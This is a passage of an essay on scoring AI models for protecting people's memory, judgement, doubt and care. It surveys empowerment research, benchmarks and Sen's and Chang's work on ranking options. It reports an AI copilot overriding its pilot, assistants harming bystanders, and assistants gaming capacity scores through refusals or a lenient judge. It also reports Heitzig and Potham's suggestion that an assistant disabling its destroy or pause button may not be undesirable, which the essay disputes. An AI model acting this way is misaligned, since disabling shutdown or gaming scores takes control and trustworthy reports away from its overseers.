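An exam taken without AI can show that pupils have learned less, but only when it is too late to help those pupils. To train an assistant to protect people's abilities, a developer needs a way to score each possible action before the assistant takes it. Clicks and ratings already supply such scores. The best-developed equivalent for a capacity standard is empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

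### Counting reachable states

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 with the mathematics of communication. They treated the world as a channel, with a person's actions going in and states of the world coming out. Empowerment is the most information that can pass through this channel, or the greatest mutual information between her actions A and the resulting states S:

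empowerment = maximum of I(A; S), over all ways of choosing actions

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about the resulting state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after he sees her action.

Suppose she has four actions, and each reliably leads to a different state. If she picks them equally often, the observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which state she reached. If he saw her action, he needs none, so her empowerment is 2 bits. With eight such states it is 3 bits, and with k states it is log2(k). Unreliable actions count for less. If she has two actions that each produce the intended state nine times out of ten and the other state otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

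The formula does not depend on whether she wants any of these states. Suppose the student has four outcomes open to her on Monday: hand in the assistant's essay, hand in her notes, get an extension or hand in nothing. If the assistant taught her to write the essay herself, she would have a fifth, and her empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 2.3. If it instead offered its own essay in four more typefaces, she would have eight, and her empowerment would rise to 3 bits.

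A designer could fix this by treating all the typefaces as one state, but would then be deciding which differences matter to people. Researchers adopted empowerment partly to avoid such decisions.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that tries to infer what someone wants can do harm if it guesses wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed increasing the person's empowerment instead, so that she can reach her goal whatever it is. They first tried this in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a grid of squares, where the assistant could move four heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. The table compares their method with assistants that inferred the person's goal from her movements.

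| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that tried to infer her goal failed when they moved a block onto the square she was heading for. She then waited beside it, which gave them no further clue. The assistant that used empowerment avoided this mistake but was slower than one that guessed her goal correctly.

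Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls. They trained two copilots by rewarding successful landings, but gave neither the location of the landing site. One copilot also received a bonus when random steering from the craft's current position would lead to widely varying places. This variation is a rough substitute for empowerment that a computer can calculate quickly. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained on the bonus and 17% with the other. The bonus had taught the copilot to keep the craft stable, which made steering easier.

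But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept every landing site within reach but prevented the pilot from landing.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the idea work in more complex settings by using the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum in the formula. They call this effective empowerment. The assistant can estimate it by observing which actions lead to which later states. In one cramped kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a team with this assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 with a random assistant and 5 with one that used Du's method. It also did best in two other kitchens. The partners were simulated, so these results do not show how well it would help real people.

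Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. One condition is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. This is a problem in the typeface case, because it makes a new typeface as likely a goal as a new skill.

Effective empowerment also measures freedom differently. Someone who always takes the same action in a given situation has an effective empowerment of zero there, even if she could have done seven other things, because an observer learns nothing new from seeing her act. In Sen's terms, the original measure is closer to capability, and effective empowerment is closer to functioning.

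### Completing only the predictable parts

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Calculating empowerment over all the programs someone might write is impractical, so they used the predictability of the next stretch of code as a proxy. When that code is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence over the result by typing it, so the assistant should write it and stop where she has a real decision to make.

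To train the assistant, they cut existing programs off at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that actually followed. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch of code whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of 90%. With the threshold of about 80% that they used in simulations, the assistant suggests two tokens, because three would have a total probability of only 73%. With the threshold of about 6% that they used with real people, it suggests 26.

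The training used no human ratings, and another language model wrote even the programs. In simulations where that model also played the programmer, the method more than doubled one small assistant's share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. In a study of 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant than a version of the same model without this training whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens.

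| | Trained to empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

This is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves decisions to them. However, all the tasks were competitive programming problems, and the study measured how people used the suggestions but didn't test what they could program afterwards without suggestions.

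The shortcut may suit experts better than learners. An expert doesn't need practice writing routine loops, but a beginner learns to write them by doing it. Similarly, a language model can probably predict much of an ordinary essay introduction, so an assistant trained this way might write the student's introduction for her every week. She would still choose her thesis, but she wouldn't get practice introducing it.

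### Counting attainable goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) counts goals instead of states. A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true, so the single goal "the essay is finished" can include the finished essay in every typeface. Heitzig and Potham avoid single states as goals partly because the count would behave badly if the model of the world became more detailed.

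The assistant estimates the probability V that the person would reach each goal if she had it, taking into account her habits, her mistakes and what other people are likely to do. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham prefer, her power in bits is:

power = log2(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

If she can reach k goals for certain, this again gives log2(k). Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Two certain goals give her 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log2(1) = 0.

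The measure also accounts for people getting lost among too many options. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and a person chooses noisily, with a reliability β of 2 on the scale researchers use to model preferences.

| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power (bits) | Bits if she never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.3 |

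Six options are best for her, and twenty are hardly better than two. An assistant that maximised the original measure would offer as many options as it could.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The assistant didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

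*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), by the same pair, derives much of the measure from explicit axioms and credits Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. Unlike Nussbaum, the pair offer no list of capabilities that deserve protection, because they consider such a list hard to compile. Instead, they count any condition a person might desire. This avoids a dispute about the good life, but it also means the measure cannot rank the ability to write above something trivial that is equally attainable. They propose as a working hypothesis that an assistant can be safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals, and they leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

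### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep her calendar flexible by booking every good meeting room. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

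| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nothing in the assistants' training gave them a reason to consider the bystander, and they harmed him in several ways. One assistant occupied the square he was trying to reach. Another left him trapped in a corner, since freeing him would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred goals often froze him when he came near the user, probably because his movements interfered with their plans.

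The percentages come from tiny simulated worlds with people who never adapt, so they don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders. The comparison does show that harm to bystanders is not limited to empowerment. Goal inference harmed them more often in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this training raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

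Adding up people's bits can still sacrifice the bystander if the user gains enough, because 4 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander rank above 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's rule reverses this ranking. It gives each person a shortfall of 2 to the power of minus their bits, and minimises the total. Two people with 2 bits each have a total shortfall of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while 4 bits and 1 bit give 0.06 + 0.5 = 0.56. The rule also protects a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, their total shortfall is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's shortfall is already 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other gains.

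This is a reasonable rule for dividing power, but someone has to choose it, just as preferentists have to choose how to weigh one user's satisfaction against another's. The student's assistant would also have to identify the bystanders, who include every classmate who writes his own essays if her course grades on a curve.

### Scoring an assistant's replies

Benchmarks test a model more directly, by scoring its replies to a fixed set of prompts. Most of the benchmarks that Laukkonen and colleagues survey test for failures, such as falsehoods, toxic language or help with harmful acts. A model can pass many of these tests by refusing to answer, which would not help anyone learn to write. Two benchmarks from 2025 come closer to a capacity standard.

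*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores whether an assistant supports people's control over their own lives. It tests whether the assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps appropriate social boundaries. Language models write the users' requests and score the replies against a rubric. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

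The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of goods. Its 1,229 questions concern character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and language models judge the replies to the rest. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and none reached the benchmark's pass mark in every area. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

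The benchmark combines the seven areas with a geometric mean, so that a model can't easily make up for a weak area with strong ones. A model with 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh gets 77, instead of the 81 that an ordinary average would give. The geometric mean helps with balance, but the total still depends on which areas the designers included. Someone who thinks faith has no place in a test of AI systems will interpret the same score of 72 differently. Laukkonen and colleagues caution against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise.

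Newer models have replaced those that either team tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what people use today. Both benchmarks and the 2026 EUDAIMONIA checks for engagement hooks are also limited because they examine messages rather than people. An assistant may score well for encouraging the student to draft her own introduction, even if she then pastes the request into another chatbot.

### Options and faculties

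The table sets both kinds of measure beside the four faculties.

| Faculty | How it affects empowerment | Reply that a benchmark might reward | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | counts if it helps her reach more states | encourages her to learn | what she remembers a month later |
| Judgement | counts when she picks the right means | leaves an important decision to her | how well she decides |
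| Doubt | counts for nothing when she corrects a bad aim | corrects a false claim | whether she spots the next one herself |
| Care | can lower it, because commitments close off options | keeps appropriate social boundaries | whether she attends to the people around her |

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does best on judgement, because it rises when a person chooses more reliably among her options. But it covers only her choice of means. If she questions her aim and replaces it with a better one, her measured power stays the same, because the measure already counted both aims.

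Care conflicts directly with counting options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who can take far fewer kinds of holiday after having a child. The researchers do not want an assistant to discourage people from having children, but the formula by itself would count against having one. The conflict is sharper with effective empowerment. A woman who visits a friend every Sunday without fail scores zero on Sundays because she is perfectly predictable, while someone who decides by tossing a coin can score a full bit.

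A defender of empowerment could answer that it shouldn't be used alone. Du and colleagues combined it with a reward for landing, and a developer could add separate scores for memory, doubt and care. The developer would still have to measure those faculties and decide how to weigh each one against bits of empowerment.

### How training could exploit a capacity score

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour its designers didn't intend. The hovering copilot is a real example from work on empowerment. Suppose a company instead rewarded its assistant for how well students write without it at the end of term. The assistant could raise that score by refusing to write essays, so that students have to practise. Some would learn more, but a student who works nights and needed the essay by Monday would hand in nothing, and the score wouldn't include her loss.

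Refusal could also raise the average score without teaching anyone. Suppose half the students would score 50 on an unaided test and half would score 70, for an average of 60. If the weaker half get tired of the exercises and leave for another product, the average rises to 70. The company can prevent this by counting everyone who started, but only if it can still test those who left.

Rewarding each student's improvement creates a different problem, because an assistant can make the improvement look larger by lowering the first score. If it administers the tests itself, it could do this by giving confusing instructions at the start of term. A fixed test also encourages drilling. An assistant rewarded for students' performance on timed 300-word arguments would teach that format, and might leave students unable to organise a long essay.

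Benchmarks that score replies are even easier to exploit. If a developer trains an assistant on the judging model's scores, the judge becomes another reward model. For example, the assistant might write a student's whole essay and then ask her what she would change. A judge that rewards invitations to think would score this reply well, even though the student would hand in the essay unchanged.

Heitzig and Potham list several such risks for their measure. An assistant might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate. It might disable the button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and if it considered itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too. They suggest these effects may not be undesirable, since the assistant would do these things only when they increase total human power. But their argument depends on the measure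 being right, and a pause button is most valuable for stopping an assistant whose measure is wrong.

Their main safeguard is soft maximisation, in which the assistant usually picks actions with higher scores but doesn't always pick the highest. This makes the assistant less likely to push a flawed measure to an extreme, but it wouldn't help much if most of the high-scoring actions shared the same flaw, such as withholding the essay.

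### Testing without the assistant

Most of these measures also count abilities that people have only while the assistant is there. Suppose the student can produce two kinds of writing by herself and six more with the assistant. If the assistant is always available, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives her 3 bits of power, the same as if she had learned to write all eight. To correct for this, they propose making the assistant assume that it may fail or turn against people. If it assumes it will be unavailable 10% of the time, her power is log2(2 + 6 × 0.81), or 2.8 bits, so teaching her the other six would add only 0.2 bits. If it assumes it will be unavailable half the time, her power is 1.8 bits, and teaching her would add 1.2. The assistant's incentive to teach therefore depends heavily on the probability of failure its designers choose.

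A longitudinal test would measure what students can do without the assistant. A university could give students an unaided writing test at the start of the year, then randomly assign them to an assistant that writes essays, one that comments on drafts, or none. At the end of the year, it would test everyone again without AI, on new topics, with markers who did not know which group each student was in. Another test after a month without any assistant would show whether students who had got worse were only out of practice. The university would need about 400 students in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations.

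The writing tests would cover judgement and some memory, and the researchers could test doubt by comparing how much sound and unsound arguments sway each student. Care is harder to test, but friends and family could report whether a student listens to them and keeps her promises, although they might notice only large changes.

Repeated testing can affect the result. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which asking people about their preferences helped form those preferences. Similarly, a monthly writing test would give students practice they would not otherwise get. Two tests a year are therefore better than twelve for this purpose, even though they produce less data.

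Such a trial is far too slow to score individual replies, and the company might replace the model before it ended. It could still check the faster measures. If students whose assistants score well on encouraging learning also write better alone a year later, a developer has some reason to train on that score. The developer would need to repeat the trial after training, because a score can stop tracking what it was meant to measure once a model learns to raise it. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

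## Is the capacity standard too vague?

Before a university could run that trial, someone would have to decide which parts of an essay show judgement, how large a drop in marks would matter, and what to conclude if students' judgement improved while their memory got worse. A critic can object that the capacity standard doesn't answer these questions, while a company can count return visits without having to answer them. This objection combines three complaints that need different answers.

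### Unclear words, unclear amounts and conflicts

Words like "judgement" and "care" have borderline cases. Suppose an assistant reminds a man every Sunday to ring his mother and suggests what to ask her. He now rings every week, but observers could disagree about whether the assistant has strengthened his care for her or he is just following the reminders.

It can also be unclear how much of a capacity is enough. A patient who asks an AI medical assistant about her drugs should doubt some of its answers, because if she never checks them she may one day take a dangerous dose. But if she checks every answer, she might as well read the leaflets herself. Some amount of checking in between is enough, but it isn't obvious how much.

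Finally, a system can strengthen one faculty while it weakens another. A lonely widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot that is warm and always agrees with him. After six months he asks after his neighbours and has rung his brother for the first time in years. He has also stopped questioning what he hears, and believes the chatbot's mistaken account of his pension. He now shows more care for others but less doubt. Even if everyone agreed on what "care" and "doubt" mean, and he had enough of each, they could disagree about whether the chatbot has been good for him.

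Only the phone calls and the drug leaflets involve vagueness in the strict sense. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang holds that when a decision depends on a vague concept, people may make it more precise in one way or another, even arbitrarily. Countries do this when they set the voting age at 18, although judgement develops gradually. A developer could similarly count the man's calls as care only if he keeps ringing for a month after the reminders stop, and advise the patient to check any answer that would change a dose. Other people might draw these lines elsewhere, but there are limits, and a company that counted heart reactions as care would be misusing the word. A sharper definition doesn't help the widower, because it can't determine how much doubt his brother is worth.

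### Ranking assistants without agreed weights

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying the best option. He imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop terrorists from either destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, where nobody would die, or killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still be unable to say that either choice is at least as good as the other. Yet he can easily judge that losing Nineveh would be less terrible than losing the whole of Syria. His judgments form what mathematicians call a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options but not others.

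Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Ashraf has two maximal options and no optimal one. He can reasonably choose either, but not an option worse than both.

A university could compare three assistants in the same way. Suppose each student uses one of them for a year, and the university then tests the students and scores each capacity from 0 to 10. The scores here are invented.

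| Assistant | Memory | Judgement | Doubt | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

X scores higher than Y on memory, judgement and care, and the two score the same on doubt. X therefore ranks above Y whatever positive weights the four faculties are given, so the university can reject Y without deciding which faculty matters most.

X leads Z by two points on memory and one on care, while Z leads by two on doubt and one on judgement. If the four weights are m, j, d and c, the difference between their totals is:

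X − Z = 2m − j − 2d + c = 2(m − d) + (c − j)

If people agree that memory counts at least as much as doubt, and care at least as much as judgement, neither bracket can be negative. X is then never worse than Z, although nobody has named a single weight. Without some further agreement of this kind, the order depends on who does the weighing:

| Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
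| 30% each for memory and care, 20% each for judgement and doubt | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 30% each for judgement and doubt, 20% each for memory and care | 6.0 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

People who disagree about exact weights often agree on their limits. *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri, 2013) quotes an example from Sen in which people think that one good should count a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as another. They all accept a weight between a fifth and a half, which is enough to rank some pairs of options that were unranked before. In the university's case, Z wins if everyone thinks that memory counts at most half as much as doubt and that care counts no more than judgement. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen showed that a ranking usually becomes complete well before people agree on one set of weights.

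The university may also have left X and Z unranked because it hasn't finished testing them. Sen calls such gaps in a ranking tentative, and thinks people can act reasonably before filling them. He gives the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, even though either would have saved its life. If both assistants are better than none and term starts in September, the university should pick one.

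### What the scores presuppose

To rank X above Y, the testers need only know which assistant did better on each faculty. To compare X with Z, they also need to know how a point on the memory test compares with a point on the doubt test. If they had marked the doubt test more generously at the top and given Z a 9 instead of a 7, Z would beat X with equal weights, even though no student had changed. A statement like "memory counts at least as much as doubt" therefore means little until someone has fixed both scales.

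The testers must also avoid counting the same strength twice. If they test doubt by asking students to find the flaws in an argument, they are partly testing judgement, so Z, which leads on both, would get credit twice. Leaving something out is just as risky. If the university added a fifth score for persistence and Y did best on it, X would no longer beat Y under every set of positive weights.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a gain in one faculty can make up for a loss in another. Bellanca and Biggeri criticise Sen for neglecting choices where this fails. In their version of the fable, the donkey is so weak that it needs both oats and water, but they lie in opposite directions and it can reach only one. Setting a minimum for each faculty prevents the worst of these cases, but the sum could still be misleading above that minimum.

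### Machines that recognise hard choices

Sen would let the university choose either X or Z. Chang thinks some choices of this kind demand more from the person making them. She calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically the options are very different in kind, each is better in some respects, and their overall value is similar. Examples are a career as a physician or an architect, and a life in the country or the city. Chang holds that the fact that two options are on a par does not justify choosing between them by tossing a coin.

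Ruth Chang argues that current AI systems make no room for hard choices. She proposes designing machines that recognise these choices and bring in a person when they occur. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper, the person can then commit to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. They can also drift into whatever is easiest, which Chang considers a shame. She compares an AI that decides for people to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be good, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

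The student's assistant could describe two ways of working with her during her degree. One would help her remember what she reads and discuss it with others, and the other would make her a sharper critic. If she commits to criticism, she and the assistant both have a basis for deciding what to do the next time these aims conflict.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, criticises Chang for not specifying which kind of AI she means or explaining why it must recognise hard choices, which people have never asked of older software. But Wang agrees that a system which maximises one weighted total cannot recognise them, because one option's total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another's. Listing every option that no other beats on all counts doesn't help either. The list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because having cake is better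 on one count, providing cake.

Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when their rankings differ, which closely resembles Sen's method. If the three sets of weights used for the university's assistants were three such models, none would rank Y first, and they would differ on X and Z. A system with only the equal weights would report a tie. That is wrong because a small improvement would settle a tie but doesn't settle this choice, just as the extra hundred dollars doesn't settle the emigrant's choice between two countries. If Z improved by half a point on care, it would win with equal weights, but the model that favours memory and care would still score X higher, by 6.0 to 5.85.

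Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity is not transitive, which creates a difficulty for robots. In the same example, X is on a par with both Z and the improved Z, but the improved Z is better than Z. A program that treated "on a par" like "equal" and inferred new rankings from old ones would wrongly conclude that Z and the improved Z are equal.

Wang explores the idea conceptually but hasn't tested it. It would also be too slow for some uses. A self-driving car, for example, would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver. More importantly, Chang's proposal gives the student a say in hard choices, but the developer decides which choices reach her by setting which weights the models may use. If the weights are almost identical, the system will rarely treat a choice as hard. If they cover every positive combination, it will stop to ask whenever neither option is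 at least as good as the other on every count.

### Learning a word from cases

People use many evaluative words well without a formula, including thick concepts such as "negligent", "cruel" and "honest". In 1932 the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who claimed to have found a decomposed snail in her bottle. Three years later, in an Australian case, the Privy Council held a clothing manufacturer liable to a man who got dermatitis from woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from the factory. The judges didn't need a formula for negligence to decide these cases. In each case the maker could have prevented the harm, and the customer had no practical way of finding the fault.

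Teachers, students and developers could work out "judgement" and "dependence" in the same way. They might agree that an assistant fails a student who has said she wants to learn if it hands her finished essays, but does not fail the nurse who needs to pass one course if it does the same. They would then compare each new case with these and record their reasons, as thick models of value are meant to do. This should help a good deal in deciding what counts as a faculty, and somewhat in deciding how much is enough. It helps less when faculties conflict, although courts do make a similar trade-off when they weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

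People apply "negligent" consistently to clear cases, such as a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. They disagree about a doctor who misses a rare disease, but the word is still useful. However, the comparison makes the capacity standard look stronger than it is, because courts have generations of decisions to build on, lawyers on both sides, and judges who can overturn a bad ruling. Courts also don't let a manufacturer decide whether it was negligent.

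### How exact the rivals are

Engagement is much easier to measure. The company behind the widower's companion knows how many evenings he used it and for how long, and would count him as a success. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in a recommender system, then "daily active users" in the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. These numbers are exact, but the company couldn't tell from them whether he has rung his brother.

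Preferences also look exact once a developer has turned them into rewards, but the gap of 0.85 between the full essay and the outline depended on the choice of raters, the wording of the question and the model that turned their answers into a number. Other defensible choices would have produced a different number, and perhaps the opposite ranking. Edelman and colleagues add that the possible comparisons are endless, so a developer has to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, a developer might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, but would think of that question only with some idea of integrity already in mind. Preferentists therefore also rely on vague concepts when they write the questions that produce their numbers.

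The answers can also be unclear. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may simply prefer it, may have picked at random because the choice was hard, or may have thought about it until she preferred it. A record of her choice looks the same in all three cases.

Adding up preferences requires rough comparisons between people, which Sen has defended. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) observes that anyone can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without measuring everyone's happiness exactly. He argues that such limited comparisons are often enough for a social decision, and that mathematics lets us specify how imprecise they are. A preferentist who accepts this can hardly reject the capacity standard just for comparing faculties roughly.

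One remaining advantage of engagement and preferences is that anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer once a company has published its data and method. Two observers judging whether the same man's phone calls show "care" may disagree.

### Room for the developer

Vagueness matters most when the company that sells an assistant also interprets the standard. Suppose it promises that its assistant strengthens students' judgement, but the essays they write without it get worse. The company can reply that students now exercise judgement by choosing between drafts. If critics show that the students choose badly too, it can reply that they have more time for their friends, which strengthens their capacity for care. If the company can keep reinterpreting its promise, no result will prove that it failed. Under the engagement standard, a company that lost half its users could not claim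 to have succeeded.

A company that sold Z could also look at the university's results before setting the weights, and then announce that judgement and doubt deserve 30% each. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's observation that many technologists work in a similar way, assigning weights to several criteria and adjusting them until the results seem acceptable. Wang describes the same practice in self-driving cars, where engineers use test scenarios to set the weights for safety, comfort and progress, and nobody claims that the final numbers are a defensible ethical judgement. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) look for vagueness in the design, training and deployment of AI systems. A company could use vagueness at each of these stages by choosing which faculties to protect when it designs the assistant,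 which replies to reward in training, and which students to test once the assistant is in use.

Sen's method limits this freedom, because Y can't rank first under any choice of positive weights. To make Y look best, a company that sold it would have to change the tests or the list of faculties, so someone else should set both before the results come in. The company also doesn't have to make the final choice. Wang cites research on donated livers by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far an organ should travel to reach a sicker patient. They identified the rules that did worse than some alternative on every measure that mattered, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A developer could similarly publish the results for X and Z and let universities or students choose.

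Some gaps in the standard will appear only when it is used. Edelman and colleagues object that developers who rely on vague written principles have to keep patching them after failures, such as an AI moderator banning members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Courts also revise their rules after hard cases, but they publish their reasons. If a company revises its standard in private, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixing a flaw or excusing its own conduct.

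The company could make failure provable by defining it before term starts. It could announce that its assistant will have failed on judgement if, in an unaided essay at the end of the year, students who use it score more than five marks below a randomly chosen group without one. The five-mark threshold is arbitrary, but Chang allows this kind of tightening for vague concepts. The company could still claim that its assistant had made students more caring, and nobody yet has a good enough test to prove it wrong. It should not be able to use that claim to excuse a measured fall in judgement.

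## Is the capacity standard culturally specific or paternalistic?

A company that sets its tests in advance can't change them later to suit itself, but people in Lagos, Jakarta and Boston may disagree about which capacities the tests should reward. Some will also question whether a company should be looking after the minds of adults. These objections are separate, because a standard that suited every culture could still be paternalistic, and a company could leave every choice to its users while offering them only one culture's idea of a good mind.

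The cultural objection is that people disagree about how much memory, judgement, doubt and care each matter and how they should be used. For example, they disagree about when to doubt, whose judgement should settle a question, and whom to care for first. Few critics would deny that people in every culture have these faculties.

The university that compared assistants X, Y and Z could rank X above Y despite disagreement about how much each faculty matters, because X beat Y under any positive weights. Disagreement about the proper use of a faculty is harder to handle. Suppose another assistant matches X on memory, judgement and care but scores 7 on doubt, where X scores 5. It beats X under any positive weights. But a pastor who thinks his students already question too much would rank it below X, and the method cannot represent his view because it assumes that more of each faculty is always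 better.

### The four faculties in other traditions

Religious traditions that prize faith have often prized some kinds of doubt too. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali described his own in *Deliverance from Error*, early in the twelfth century. He noticed that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religion, and concluded that inherited belief is not knowledge. He went on to doubt his senses and then reason itself for about two months, and credited his recovery to a light from God rather than to an argument. He valued doubt, but thought few people should turn it on the foundations of their faith. In one of his last works, he told ordinary believers to leave the questions of speculative theology to people who understood them.

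John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century English convert to Catholicism who became a cardinal, wrote that "ten thousand difficulties do not make one doubt," meaning that a believer may have no answer to an objection and still be certain. He also held that a believer can investigate the evidence for his faith but cannot inquire whether that faith is true, because someone who inquires has not yet made up his mind.

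Both men could accept a test that compares how much sound and unsound arguments sway a person. Al-Ghazali wrote a book exposing what he considered bad arguments by philosophers. But both men would object to an assistant that asked a devout student every evening whether she had considered that God might not exist. A developer can respect that objection by testing whether she can spot a bad argument and letting her decide which beliefs to question. Some communities discourage that ability because people who have it may find bad arguments in sermons. Defenders of the capacity standard should admit that it conflicts with those communities.

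Individual judgement raises a different problem in Confucian role ethics, as the American scholars Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call their reading of the tradition. They hold that a person consists of her roles, such as daughter, student or neighbour, with no separate self behind them. She therefore judges well as a daughter by seeing what a good daughter would do in her situation. In the *Analects*, a duke boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that doing so is upright. His answer would score poorly on a test of judgement that rewarded impartial verdicts.

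But Confucians do not equate fulfilling a role with obedience. Xunzi, in the third century BC, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. The Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan finds two elements of moral autonomy in the classical texts, willing endorsement of morality and reflection on how to live by it, but not the idea that each person is the author of the moral law. So Confucians need judgement as much as anyone, but they would not measure it by a student's independence from her teachers.

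They might also teach her differently. Confucius says he once went a whole day without food and a whole night without sleep in order to think, gained nothing, and concluded that study was better. A student taught in this spirit might read and imitate many good essays before writing her own. For her, a finished essay from the assistant could be a model to learn from, and it would do harm only if she handed it in as her own. Two universities could therefore use the same unaided writing test in June but want the assistant to behave very differently in October.

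Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, challenges the idea that care belongs to an individual. If care exists between people, giving one student 6 out of 10 for it measures the wrong thing. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose built an account of African philosophy on Ubuntu's best-known expression, a Nguni saying that a person is a person through other people. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, writing about African thought more broadly, held that human beings become persons gradually, by taking on obligations to their community.

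Suppose a woman's uncle dies in Durban, and her AI assistant writes to the relatives, collects money for the funeral and orders the food. She grieves as much as she would have without it, so a test of her feelings would show nothing wrong. But her cousins, who would have spent three evenings together dividing up this work, get efficient messages instead and know each other a little less well than they would have. A developer could detect this only by asking the family. The earlier suggestion of asking friends whether a student listens and keeps her promises would partly do this, but it would still score only the student.

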